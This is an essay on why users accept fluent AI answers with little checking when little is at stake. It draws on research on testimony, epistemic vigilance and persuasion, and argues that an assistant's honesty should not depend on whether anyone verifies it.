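# How low user stakes affect vigilance toward fluent AI answers, and what honesty standards follow

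## The argument and its terms

People learn most of what they know about history, medicine or their own town from other people. The usual reason, given by Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, is that nobody has the time or means to master every subject. People now also learn some of it from AI assistants, chat programs that run on language models and answer questions in ordinary prose, and these are sometimes wrong, as people are.

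Suppose someone out for a walk asks an assistant, in passing, when the road bridge at the edge of town opened. The assistant replies in two smooth sentences that the bridge opened in 1931, after three years of work, and that it replaced a ferry. The walker thinks "older than I expected" and asks about the weather. The bridge actually opened in 1934, but the walker never finds out and loses nothing by the mistake.

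If a neighbour had given the date, it would have been testimony, a claim that one party offers and another may believe on that party's word. Philosophers disagree about the definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out several. C. A. J. Coady requires the speaker to have the relevant competence, authority or credentials, and to address people who need evidence on an open question. Elizabeth Fricker drops nearly all such conditions. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes speaker testimony, in which a speaker reasonably intends to convey information, from hearer testimony, in which a hearer reasonably takes an act of communication to convey it. Hearer testimony comes closest to the bridge answer because it doesn't depend on the assistant's intentions, though anyone who denies that an assistant communicates would reject even this description.

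From here on, machine testimony means a claim that an AI system produces and a user takes as information. The term leaves open whether the system asserts anything. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) describes a live dispute on this point, since assertion seems to require beliefs and intentions that language models may lack. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) adds that ordinary testimony involves a speaker who takes responsibility for the claim. The argument below depends only on how users treat the claim. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) seems right that people in ordinary conversation treat an assistant much as they would an informant, even if some researchers and professionals treat its output as raw data to verify.

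The walker also accepted the date. Accepting a claim means treating it as true in thought or action, whether or not the person has evaluated it. Someone can accept a claim without saying "thanks" or "I see".

### Vigilance, scrutiny and verification

Did the walker let their guard down? The exchange alone cannot settle that, because "guard" covers three different things.

Vigilance is a hearer's monitoring of a source and its claims for signs of error or deceit. The term comes from *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), which argues that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for this monitoring. Some assess the source (whether the speaker is competent and honest) and others assess the content (whether the claim fits with what the hearer already believes). The paper holds that vigilance is compatible with trust, though not with blind trust. It compares this to a crowded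 street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but also track one another's paths, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when somebody lurches.

Scrutiny is the effort a hearer spends evaluating a particular claim. The walker would have scrutinised the date by wondering whether a ferry was still running in 1931, or whether the ironwork looks later. Verification means checking a claim against evidence independent of the speaker, such as the plaque on the bridge or a newspaper archive. Typing "are you sure?" is scrutiny without verification. Biswas and Lin (2026) point out in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* that such a request can send the user back to the system that made the claim.

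A failure to verify therefore does not show a lack of vigilance. The assistant may have been right about local matters before, a road bridge from 1931 is unremarkable, and bridges do replace ferries. A walker who registered all this, without quite noticing, has judged both the source and the claim plausible and has moved on for a reason. That walker might have questioned an answer of 1731. Another walker might have accepted 1731 too, but both behave identically when the answer is 1931. They differ in how they would have reacted to a worse claim or a worse source, which no transcript of the bridge exchange records.

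The same difficulty affects measurement. Biswas and Lin use "scrutiny" for the visible act of asking an assistant to support an answer or disputing it. They warn that such acts do not reveal private trust or successful verification. Scrutiny in the sense of effort is even harder to observe, because a user who pauses over a date for ten seconds, or looks it up in another window, leaves the same record as one who does neither.

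Users can also be vigilant without catching errors. In *The Evolution of Testimony*, Michaelian distinguishes bare vigilance, which is watching for deception whether or not one often detects it, from effective vigilance, which often succeeds. Michaelian is concerned with lies, but the distinction also applies to honest mistakes. A sense of what is plausible can catch a wrong date of 1731 for a bridge, but it can't distinguish 1931 from 1934, where only verification would have helped.

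### Stakes and fluency

The user's stakes are what the user loses if a claim they accept is false. The walker would lose almost nothing. Stakes depend on how the answer is used, not on the topic, so an engineer who asks the same question to find out which loading rules the bridge's builders followed could lose a lot from a wrong answer. Total stakes are the losses from false claims summed over everyone who accepts them, including third parties. If a teacher puts 1931 on a worksheet and a local reporter prints it, the mistake reaches people who never used the assistant.

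Fluency is the ease with which a person reads and understands a statement. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, define it as a subjective experience, so "fluent prose" is shorthand for text that produces this experience in the reader. Fluency has little to do with elegance, and a dull list can be more fluent than an ornate paragraph.

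Fluency affects scrutiny through how people judge truth. According to Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, they consider whether a claim fits with other things they know, is coherent, is supported by evidence, is accepted by other people, and comes from a credible source. They can assess each of these by working through the details or by noticing how easy the claim is to process. Relying on ease takes far less effort and favours accepting fluent claims on all five criteria. Schwarz also holds that ease has less influence when people have the motivation and capacity to consider other information. If so, low stakes and fluency should reinforce each other, since people with little to lose have little motivation to look past the feeling of ease.

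### The seven steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. People scrutinise a claim less when being wrong would cost them little.
2. Fluent wording makes people more likely to accept a claim.
3. An assistant's wording is about equally fluent whether the claim is true or false.
4. In most uses the user's stakes are low, and users verify few claims.
5. So users often accept false machine claims.
6. Errors that cost each user little can cost much in total, and developers can prevent them more cheaply than users can.
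7. So an assistant's honesty should not depend on whether anyone checks it.

The first step assumes that evaluation takes effort and people economise on it. Sperber and colleagues expect hearers to keep vigilance to a bare minimum when a claim has no possible relevance to them. Let $p$ be the chance that a claim is false, $L$ the user's stakes, and $c$ the effort of a check that would reliably expose an error. Checking is worthwhile only when $pL > c$. If the walker puts the chance of error at one in five, and being wrong would mean ten seconds of embarrassment, the expected loss is two seconds, so a two-minute search of the archive isn't worthwhile. Skipping a check therefore need not be lazy. But users have to estimate $p$ for themselves, and if smooth prose lowers that estimate, they will skip some checks that were worth making.

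The first step of the argument, that low stakes erode vigilance, is a causal claim and needs causal evidence. Chat records showing that users question assistants less about trivia than about medicine would not be enough. Trivial questions might be easier, so that users already know roughly what a right answer looks like. A bridge's opening date may take longer to check than a dose on a packet, and people who ask idle questions may differ from people who ask anxious ones. To support the claim, a comparison would have to keep the answer, its source and the effort of checking it fixed, raise only what the user stands to lose, and find that scrutiny increases. If scrutiny stays low, something other than low stakes is holding it down, perhaps habit, trust or not knowing how to check. If scrutiny does increase, "vigilance" may still be the wrong word for what low stakes reduced, since the background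 monitoring could have been running all along. More scrutiny also doesn't guarantee fewer errors, because the walker could think hard about the 1931 date and still believe it.

The second and third steps cause harm only in combination. Reber and Unkelbach argue that fluency is a reliable cue to truth as long as most of the statements a person meets are true. But if an assistant's false answers read as easily as its true ones, ease of reading doesn't help tell them apart, and any extra confidence the reader draws from it has no basis. A reader who accepts every smooth answer from a mostly accurate assistant will still be mostly right, but only because the assistant is accurate. There is some reason to expect the third step to hold. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) traces errors partly to the basic training of language models, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text and which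 favours coherent wording over factual accuracy. This doesn't prove the step, because developers train their models further after that stage, and an assistant that hedged its weak answers and stated its strong ones flatly would give readers some indication of which to trust.

Step five requires a premise missing from the list, that assistants make false claims at some appreciable rate. The word "often" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to the share of false answers that users accept or to the share of all answers that are both false and accepted. If 20 of 1,000 answers are false and users accept 18 of those 20, the first share is 90 per cent and the second is 1.8 per cent. The first measures how often checking fails to catch a false answer, and the second, multiplied by an enormous number of conversations, measures the harm. More accurate assistants would reduce the harm but might make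 checking less effective, since users who rarely meet an error have less reason to look for one.

Some writers would say that this way of counting misses the main problem. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation", and holds that the harm lies in skipping the evaluation, whatever the error rate. On that view, the walker is harmed even if the bridge did open in 1931. The seven-step argument is more modest. It concerns only false claims, so it would not count against an assistant that never made one.

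In step six, small losses add up to a large one. If a wrong answer wastes one minute for each of a million people, the total is almost two years. None of them had a good reason to spend two minutes checking, and if they all had, checking would have taken twice as much time as the error wasted. A developer's correction helps every later user, but whether it takes less effort than users' checking depends on the error. A developer may be able to reduce a whole class of mistakes with one change to training and still have no practical way to get the date of one obscure bridge right. In that case, the easier remedy is for the assistant to express doubt.

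### Which steps are empirical and which are moral

The first four steps are empirical, and experiments or usage records could refute any of them. The fifth is an empirical conclusion drawn from those four and the missing premise about error rates. The sixth is also mostly empirical, but it assumes that a million one-minute losses add up to one serious loss, a value judgment that not everyone accepts.

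The seventh step is moral. Facts about users and developers can't establish what anyone should do without a moral principle, and the one used here is roughly that whoever can most easily prevent a harm ought to do so. A reader could accept all the earlier steps and still reject that principle. The conclusion could also be defended without the psychological claims, on the ground that people are entitled to honest answers whether or not they check them.

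An honesty standard is a rule about what an assistant may say, and with what confidence, given what it has reason to believe. Calibration is a match between expressed confidence and the frequency of being right, so that about eight in ten of the claims an assistant puts at 80 per cent turn out to be true. Judgment suspension is declining to answer, or to form a belief, because one does not know enough. The seventh step excludes any standard that is looser where nobody is likely to check, but leaves open whether the assistant should hedge the bridge's date or give no date.

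Human honesty may not meet that demand either. Sperber (2013) argues in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of hearers' vigilance. Michaelian thinks nearly the reverse, that communication is reliable mainly because speakers are honest and that vigilance adds a little. If Sperber is right, a user who has stopped paying attention has removed part of what keeps a human speaker honest, and an assistant would need something else to keep it honest. If Michaelian is right, hearers' vigilance never did much to keep speakers honest.

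## Whether hearers check what they are told by default

Low stakes can reduce checking only if people do some checking to begin with, and psychologists disagree about how much they do. Some think that hearers monitor speakers and claims all the time, at a low level. Others think that understanding a claim involves believing it, so doubting it takes an extra step. A third view, from research on lying, is that people believe one another until something makes them suspicious. Philosophers also disagree about whether hearers are entitled to simply believe what others say.

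### The evolutionary case for vigilance

Sperber and colleagues start from a conflict of interest between speakers and hearers. Hearers want information that is true and relevant, while speakers want to have some effect on their hearers, which a falsehood will sometimes achieve better than the truth. If speakers took full advantage of this, hearers would do better not to listen, and speakers would lose their audience. But people talk to one another constantly, so hearers must be able to adjust their trust well enough to benefit from listening. Sperber and colleagues infer that this ability evolved alongside communication.

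Some animals can do without vigilance because their signals are hard to fake. As Michaelian explains, only a high-quality peacock can produce an impressive tail. People can lie easily, so something else has to keep human speech reliable. Michaelian distinguishes two versions of the argument for vigilance, which rest on different assumptions. If lies are so common that believing everything would ruin hearers, communication could not survive without vigilance. If lies are rarer, vigilance may still be useful, but only if it does hearers less harm than the lies it catches would, and that needs separate evidence.

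Both versions concern deceit more than error. Sperber and colleagues grant that other people are wrong about as often as the hearer is and know things the hearer doesn't, so even blind reliance on their competence should benefit the hearer. The evolutionary argument therefore gives little reason to expect people to watch closely for honest mistakes, such as the wrong date for the bridge.

Sperber and colleagues argue that much of the work of constantly checking what they are told takes hearers little extra effort, because understanding a remark already requires them to call to mind some of what they know. Suppose someone who believes that Gil is a doctor hears from Lucy that he is 22. Making sense of the remark brings to mind that medical training takes years, and the hearer notices the conflict without searching for it. They then have to doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor.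 This check covers only the few beliefs that the remark brings to mind, so if Gil is 35 and Lucy says he is 32, the hearer won't notice the error.

Sperber and colleagues' evidence that people monitor speakers comes largely from research with children. Infants of 16 months notice when somebody uses a familiar word for the wrong thing. Three-year-olds prefer kind and accurate informants, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information. Adults form impressions very fast. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, judgments of trustworthiness made after seeing a face for a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with judgments made without a time limit.

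Michaelian accepts that people monitor speakers but doubts that it helps them much. Quick judgments of faces can be consistent and still wrong. The experiments with children don't show that children can spot an unknown liar, because the researchers had either told them that a puppet was a liar or let them watch it make mistakes.

Hugo Mercier, a co-author of the vigilance paper, developed a further defence with Sperber, arguing that reasoning itself evolved for dealings between speakers and vigilant hearers. A speaker whose word isn't enough can offer an argument, and the hearer can evaluate it. This answers the worry that hearers who reject whatever conflicts with their beliefs would never learn anything surprising. The theory also explains why people look mainly for evidence on their own side, since this helps them persuade others even though it makes them worse at inquiry. But this one-sidedness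 is evidence about how speakers argue, not about how well hearers evaluate arguments, and many remarks, including most statements of dates, come with no argument to evaluate.

### Understanding as believing

The rival view goes back to a disagreement between Descartes and Spinoza. As Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) explain in *Belief*, a Cartesian holds that a person who meets a new claim can accept it, reject it or suspend judgment, all by controlled processes. A Spinozan holds that people automatically believe a claim as soon as they meet it and reject it later, if at all, because rejection needs attention and working memory.

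Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compared Cartesian and Spinozan minds to libraries. A Cartesian librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on nonfiction, so an untagged book is clearly unread. A Spinozan librarian tags only the fiction, which saves work, but a new novel looks just like nonfiction until the librarian has read it. Both librarians sort their books correctly if they have enough time, so an experimenter has to interrupt a mind before it finishes sorting to find out which system it uses.

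In their first experiment, 35 students read 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", presented as definitions of words in Hopi, a Native American language. The words were nonsense, so nobody could judge the statements from prior knowledge. After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared on screen. On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. At the end, the students had to say whether each statement was true, false, unlabelled or never seen.

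The tone made little difference to true statements, which students identified correctly 55 per cent of the time without it and 58 per cent with it. For false statements, the tone reduced correct answers from 55 to 35 per cent and raised the share that students called true from 21 to 33 per cent. A general habit of guessing "true" would not explain this, because when students wrongly thought they remembered a new statement, they called it false more often than true.

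Gilbert and colleagues also tested whether people could avoid the error by expecting falsehood. They showed 20 women videos of smiling men and told them, before or after each face, whether the man's happiness was real. An interruption reduced correct identification of false smiles from 65 to 35 per cent and again did not reduce it for true ones. Learning in advance that a smile was false gave no protection. In a third experiment, students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and then saw true and false statements about it. Speed-reading a false statement about ten seconds before judging it lowered accuracy from 83.1 to 75.5 per cent. Reading may have planted a belief, as Gilbert and colleagues think, or the statement may just have seemed familiar the second time.

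The effect also extended to people's decisions. In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone gave participants crime reports that marked some statements as false, then asked them to recommend a prison sentence. Some participants were distracted by also having to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. According to the website Read the Sequences, undistracted participants recommended 6.03 years when the false statements excused the crime and 7.03 when they made it look worse, while distracted participants recommended 5.83 years and nearly twice that, respectively.

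These results support automatic belief less strongly than they first appear to. The 1990 samples were small, and the rise from 21 to 33 per cent fell just short of conventional significance, although the tone's effect on correct answers did differ significantly between true and false statements. After an interruption, students called false Hopi statements "false" about as often as "true", which means many students had not simply come away believing them. The experiments also depended on participants failing to retain an explicit label of "false", and false claims in ordinary conversation rarely come with a label.

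### When readers already know better

Sperber and colleagues object that the Hopi statements gave students no reason to care, since nothing follows from learning that a monishna is not a star. Similarly, someone who overhears a radio report about a sport they don't follow won't bother to doubt it and, if forced to guess, will probably guess that it is true. But a statement like "Patrick is a good father" would have many implications if it were false. Sperber and colleagues report that when Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) used such statements in a similar experiment, automatic acceptance disappeared.

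Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, looked at prior knowledge instead. They repeated the Hopi procedure with 36 students and real statements. Some were falsehoods that almost everybody would recognise, such as "Soft soap is edible". Students had no firm beliefs about others, such as "Toothpaste contains sulphur". The distracting tone lowered correct answers on these unfamiliar falsehoods from 55 to 45 per cent, much as Gilbert would expect. Accuracy on the obvious falsehoods fell from 83 to 79 per cent, which was fairly close to statistical significance but did not reach it. The safer conclusion is that knowledge shrinks the effect of distraction, and perhaps removes it.

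Richter and colleagues then dropped the labels and used only statements on which students had firm beliefs. They told one group to judge whether the statements were true and another to memorise them. Accuracy on a later test was 82 per cent with or without the tone, and which instruction the students received made no clear difference. They seem to have checked the statements even when nobody had asked them to.

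The most direct evidence that hearers check what they are told by default comes from an experiment in which 32 students judged the spelling of single words. The words appeared one after another and formed short sentences, whose truth was irrelevant to the task. When the last word was spelled correctly, students took about 744 milliseconds to approve it if the sentence was true and 893 if it was false. Apparently they had begun to reject the false sentence, which slowed their approval of the spelling.

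A Spinozan can reply that the students briefly believed the false sentence before rejecting it, and reaction times of this kind can't rule that out. But a belief that lasts a fraction of a second makes little difference to what a reader ends up thinking. Lasting beliefs matter more, and *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*, a recent defence of the Spinozan view, emphasises that people later use information they accepted under distraction as premises for further inferences. That fits the prison-sentence results from the crime-report study. It is also compatible with Richter's results, because the readers of the crime reports had no prior knowledge of the defendants.

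Plausibility also matters, even for new claims. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. When the statements were plausible, participants mistook false ones for true more often than the reverse. When the statements were implausible, participants more often mistook true ones for false. A fixed tendency to store everything as true would not produce this reversal, though the study was presented as a conference poster and so deserves less weight than a full paper.

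### What makes people suspicious

Timothy Levine arrived at a default of trust from a different direction, by studying how badly people detect lies. According to Levine, in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, most people are honest most of the time, and hearers believe them unless something triggers suspicion. Until then the possibility of a lie doesn't even cross their minds. Levine's triggers include:

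- a situation in which the speaker has a motive to lie
- a manner that strikes the hearer as dishonest
- a statement that the hearer already knows to be false
- a warning from somebody else

Even suspicious people may tend to believe what they are told. In Levine's first deception experiment, with Steve McCornack, participants whom the researchers had made highly suspicious still judged messages to be honest too often. Levine at first attributed this to lazy thinking but now considers it a sensible policy, since most messages are honest. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, he adds that assessing every piece of incoming information would be an unthinkable burden.

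In a typical lie-detection experiment, people watch strangers on video and judge who is lying. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review of such experiments put average accuracy at 54 per cent, where guessing would give 50. This figure partly reflects the usual design, in which half the statements are lies. Judges who called 70 per cent of all statements honest, but couldn't tell truths from lies, would be right about 70 per cent of the truths and 30 per cent of the lies, or 50 per cent overall. If nine statements in ten were honest, the same judges would score 66 per cent. A tendency to believe can therefore work better in daily life than in the laboratory, if most everyday statements are honest.

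Levine attributes the four points above chance to a few people who are hopeless liars. Michaelian repeats an analogy to an exam with 100 true-or-false questions, where everyone gets the 10 easy ones right and has to guess on the other 90. The average score would be about 55, and it would reveal little about differences between the candidates. Similarly, nearly everyone spots the transparent liars, but nobody reliably spots the rest. This would also explain why training and police experience improve lie detection so little.

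Sperber and colleagues ask how anyone could recognise a reason for suspicion without already being vigilant. Michaelian answers that a hearer has to pay some attention to follow what a speaker means, and that this is enough to notice that the speaker is sweating or talking nonsense. Sperber's own account of content checking also relies on comprehension, so the two positions are closer than they look. They disagree about whether a dedicated mechanism is always running or ordinary attention occasionally triggers deliberate scrutiny. Experiments that record only whether people believed a statement can't easily distinguish these two possibilities.

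### Whether hearers are entitled to believe

Even if people believe whatever they hear, it does not follow that they should. Sperber and colleagues trace the best-known defence of default trust to Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who thought that God had given people matching dispositions to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. Reid's conclusion that hearers are entitled to believe what they are told also requires the premise that people may rely on a natural disposition that suits their circumstances. Anyone who does not share his theology will want another reason to accept that premise.

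Coady argues that people could not have come to share the meanings of words unless most statements were true, because nobody could connect the word "rain" with rain in a community that used it at random. A common language therefore guarantees a good deal of truthful testimony, and hearers can know this without first checking anybody's record. A critic can accept this argument and still question a particular statement, because trivial remarks about rain and dinner could keep a language going while people were frequently wrong about history.

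Sperber and colleagues dispute a related assumption, that hearers have to presume a remark true in order to understand it. In their example, Andy takes Joan for an underpaid academic and worries that champagne is too expensive for her to bring to dinner. Barbara answers that Joan has money. If Andy were looking for a meaning he already agreed with, he would take Barbara to mean that Joan has some money, as nearly everyone does. Instead he takes her to mean that Joan is well off, because only that would be worth saying. Hearers have to trust a speaker tentatively to understand a remark, but they can still reject it, as Andy can here.

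Tyler Burge compares testimony to memory. Someone halfway through a long calculation relies on their memory of the earlier steps without first proving that their memory works. Burge thinks language carries content from one person to another much as memory carries it from one moment to the next, so a hearer may accept an intelligible claim "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". The comparison is weakest where speakers have interests of their own, since these can give them a motive to mislead, and memory has no motives. Other philosophers object that testimony does not just pass content along, because hearers partly construct the meaning of what they hear.

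David Hume held that nothing about a statement by itself makes it likely to be true. He thought people trust testimony because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts, and that they should trust it only as far as that experience supports. Coady objects that no individual has compared enough reports with the facts to justify the trust people have. Most of what anyone knows about the reliability of historians or doctors came from other people.

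Elizabeth Fricker avoids having to justify testimony as a whole. A hearer needs grounds for trusting this speaker on this subject, and obtains some of them by watching for signs of insincerity or incompetence. Her argument has roughly three premises:

1. Speakers are sometimes insincere or mistaken.
2. A hearer who would believe them just as readily in those cases is gullible, and gullible belief isn't knowledge.
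3. Hearers can notice enough of the signs to avoid this.

So people who learn from testimony have to monitor. Reid's followers mostly dispute the second premise, because they think a hearer with no reason for doubt has done nothing wrong.

Michaelian's evidence threatens the third premise, although he uses it against Sperber and colleagues, not Fricker. Liars give few signs that they are lying, and hearers look for the wrong ones. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64 per cent of people said liars look away. Of 46 studies that tested this, 5 found that liars avert their gaze more, 6 found that truth-tellers do, and 35 found no difference. Monitoring also takes effort, and it can offend because close questioning breaks the rules of polite conversation.

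A rough calculation shows how little accuracy of 54 per cent would contribute. Suppose that 95 per cent of statements are honest, and that a monitoring hearer passes 54 per cent of the honest statements and 46 per cent of the lies. The chance that a statement which passes is honest is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.54}{0.95 \times 0.54 + 0.05 \times 0.46} \approx 0.957.$$

Monitoring has raised the hearer's justified confidence from 95 to 95.7 per cent, but the hearer has rejected almost half of the honest statements in the process. Nearly all of that confidence comes from people being mostly honest. Michaelian thinks they are, for reasons that don't depend on clever hearers. Lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, most people feel bad about it, and people whose lies are later discovered lose their reputation. If people are mostly honest, it makes sense to believe by default and monitor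 only when something looks wrong.

Michaelian points to research on close relationships in which people were no better at detecting lies, so unfamiliarity with the speaker probably doesn't explain the poor results in studies that use strangers on video. A stronger defense of monitoring is that catching lies from a speaker's manner is only a small part of it. Hearers also notice whether a claim makes sense, whether the speaker is in a position to know, and whether the speaker has been right before. Michaelian's case concerns honesty, and he leaves open how well people judge competence, though he suspects that this contributes little too.

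Michaelian doesn't count it as vigilance when a hearer discovers a lie a week later from other evidence. But a hearer who remembers the lie and stops trusting the liar is monitoring a source in an ordinary sense, and Michaelian's explanation of honesty relies partly on such consequences. Fricker's requirement looks reasonable if it means keeping track of whether speakers prove honest, but hard to defend if it means detecting insincerity on the spot. Hume's view holds up better than might be expected, because a hearer who has learned from experience that most people are honest has a positive ground for belief even without being able to tell who is lying.

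### A plausible claim with nothing against it

When a speaker who shows no sign of deceit makes a plausible claim on a subject the hearer knows little about, Gilbert's account implies that the hearer believes it on understanding it and has no reason to take the extra step of rejecting it. On Levine's account, nothing has triggered the hearer's suspicion. Sperber and colleagues expect the hearer to monitor the claim, find no conflict and move from tentative trust to acceptance. Richter and colleagues found that readers rejected claims quickly only where they had firm knowledge, and the results of Vorms and colleagues suggest that people who misjudge plausible claims tend to err towards belief.

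So everyone predicts that the hearer will probably accept the claim, and just as readily if it is false. The date the walker is given for the bridge is such a claim, if people treat a machine's answer as they would a neighbour's. The argument about low stakes therefore doesn't require settling the dispute over defaults, at least for errors like this one.

The accounts differ on other errors. If a distracted walker heard that the bridge opened in 1731, Sperber and Richter would expect immediate doubt from anyone who knows roughly when such bridges were built, whereas Gilbert would expect some distracted hearers to go on believing it. The accounts also differ on what would help. If distraction keeps people from rejecting falsehoods, as Gilbert holds, a quiet moment should be enough for these hearers to reject 1731, though not 1931.

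## How personal stakes change scrutiny

A hearer with a quiet moment still has to decide whether to spend it on checking. The rule that a check is worthwhile when $pL > c$ assumed a check that would reliably expose an error, and few checks are that good. Rereading an answer catches less than searching for the fact elsewhere, and a search can turn up a page that repeats the mistake. Let $d$ be the chance that a check catches an error when there is one. Checking then pays only if

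$$p \times d \times L > c,$$

where $p$ is the user's own estimate of the chance of error, and $L$ and $c$ are still the user's stakes and the cost of checking.

Suppose a user thinks an answer has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. A search would catch four errors out of five and take time the user values at one dollar. The search saves an expected $0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.04$ dollars for every dollar at stake, so it is worthwhile only if the user could lose more than 25 dollars. If the answer reads so smoothly that the user's estimate falls to 1 per cent, the threshold rises to 125 dollars. A user with 50 dollars at stake would search at the first estimate but not at the second. If the true chance of error is still 5 per cent, skipping the search saves a dollar of time but loses an average of two dollars to errors the search would have caught.

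Because $p$ and $L$ multiply, low stakes and fluency strengthen each other's effect, as assumed in the seven-step argument. But fluency changes the decision to search only for people with between 25 and 125 dollars at stake. Someone with 5 dollars at stake would skip the search however the answer was worded, and someone with 500 would still search. The walker who asked about the bridge was never going to check the date, so fluency can't have discouraged them from checking, although it may have made the date easier to believe.

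The quality of the check matters as much as the stakes. Rereading the answer might take only ten cents' worth of time, but if it catches one error in fifty, it is worthwhile only when an error would lose the user more than 100 dollars. That makes it a worse use of time than the search, even though it is quicker. If a check catches no errors ($d = 0$), it is not worth doing at any stakes.

The model leaves out the chance that checking leads someone to reject a true claim, and it includes only one user's losses, not those of everyone who accepts the same answer. Nobody does this calculation while reading, either. But the model predicts that people who stand to lose more will examine what they are told more carefully, and psychologists have been testing that prediction since the 1970s.

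### The compulsory examination

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman played 145 University of Missouri students a recorded argument that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. They told the students that the new chancellor was considering policy changes and that the psychology department was rating the recordings for broadcast quality, so the students had no obvious reason to think the experiment was about their opinions.

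The researchers varied three things independently. Half the students read that any changes would take effect the following year, so they might have to sit the exam themselves. The other half read that changes were ten years off. Some believed the recording came from a report by a local high school class, and others that it came from a national commission on higher education led by a Princeton professor. Some heard eight strong arguments, with evidence such as a recovery in falling test scores at universities that had introduced the exam. The rest heard eight weak ones, such as the claim that a friend of the author had taken a similar exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The same man read every recording, and the strong and weak versions were equally long.

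The table gives the students' attitudes to the exam in standardised units, where a higher number means more support. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| Stakes and source | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Next year, expert commission | 0.64 | −0.38 |
| Next year, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| In ten years, expert commission | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| In ten years, high-school class | −0.12 | −0.64 |

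When the exam might affect them, students responded to the arguments. Averaged over the two sources, strong arguments raised support by about 1.1 units compared with weak ones, while the expert source added only 0.1. When the exam was ten years away, strong arguments raised support by about 0.3 and the expert source raised it by 0.7.

This is close to the comparison needed for the first step of the argument, because the students' stakes changed while the message and the work of thinking about it stayed the same. The study has some weaknesses. The high-stakes students were far from sure that they would face the exam, rating its likelihood at an average of 5.5 on an 11-point scale, against 2.7 for the others. The change in the source's influence only just reached statistical significance. Petty and colleagues also inferred scrutiny from the larger effect of argument quality, rather than observing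 it directly.

Low-stakes students recalled about as many arguments as high-stakes students, so they seem to have followed the recording without evaluating it. They did consider the source, preferring a national commission to a high-school class. Checking the source this way takes almost no effort and is sensible when the question won't affect the listener. Low stakes seem to have reduced scrutiny of the claims but not vigilance toward the source. Relying on the source fails when a credible source has poor grounds. After hearing the commission's weak arguments, low-stakes students averaged 0.25 and high-stakes students −0.38, although this difference was not statistically reliable.

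The design also made it easy for careful listeners to do well. Petty and colleagues chose weak arguments that had prompted mostly objections in an earlier test, so anyone who thought about them was likely to see the problem. In the model's terms, $d$ was high, but it is much lower for someone thinking hard about whether a bridge opened in 1931 or 1934.

### How much confidence is enough

The psychologist Shelly Chaiken was working on the same question, and *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, which she wrote with Ledgerwood, traces her interest to a 1975 paper by Shelley Taylor. Taylor showed women photographs of three men and gave some of them false readings of their own bodily reactions, which suggested a strong preference for one man. Women who expected no consequences rated the men in line with the readings. The readings did not sway women who expected to meet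 one of the men in a few weeks, and there was some evidence that these women looked at the pictures longer and made more critical comments.

Chaiken (1980) applied the idea to persuasion. Highly involved people changed their opinions more after hearing six arguments than after two, and the speaker's likability made no difference to them. Less involved people were influenced by the speaker's likability but not by the number of arguments. Petty and colleagues objected that listeners can notice that there are six arguments without evaluating any of them, so their own experiment kept the number of arguments fixed and varied their quality.

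According to Chaiken's theory, people stop thinking about a question once they are as confident as they want to be, a level called the sufficiency threshold. They begin with easy cues, such as the speaker's credentials, and think carefully only if these leave them below that threshold. Suppose a reader wants to be 70 per cent sure of a bridge's date and 95 per cent sure of a drug dose, and an assistant's good reputation makes them 80 per cent sure of both. They accept the date and keep thinking about the dose. If fluent wording raises their confidence in the dose to 96 per cent, they stop thinking about that as well.

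On this account, as in the inequality, higher stakes call for more thought and fluency calls for less. But the threshold is a level of confidence, and confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy. A reader who thinks for ten minutes and becomes sure enough of a wrong dose has still reached the threshold.

Maheswaran and Chaiken (1991) found that people doing an important task thought carefully about any message they read, while people doing an unimportant task thought carefully only when the message clashed with what they had been led to expect. This fits Sperber and colleagues' view that hearers notice conflicts without searching for them.

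*Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994) reports a related experiment in which only the source's credibility affected opinions when the task was unimportant. When the task was important and the arguments were clear, the arguments determined people's opinions. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source's credibility could influence how even careful readers interpreted them. High stakes therefore don't guarantee that people will judge a message independently of its source, particularly if the message is ambiguous.

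### How well the involvement effect has held up

Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, combined the results of 38 studies and found that researchers had used "involvement" to mean three different things. People whose values were at issue were about half a standard deviation harder to persuade than uninvolved people, and even strong arguments did not remove their resistance. People who expected others to judge their opinions were slightly harder to persuade. Only people whose own outcomes were at issue, like the students who might face the exam, responded as the 1981 experiment suggests. Compared with uninvolved people, they were persuaded 0.31 standard deviations more by strong arguments and 0.26 less by weak ones.

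The user's stakes, as defined here, are closest to this last kind, but real questions often involve more than one kind. Somebody who asks an assistant whether a vaccine is safe may have both a child's health and a political identity at stake, and the political identity could make them reject good evidence.

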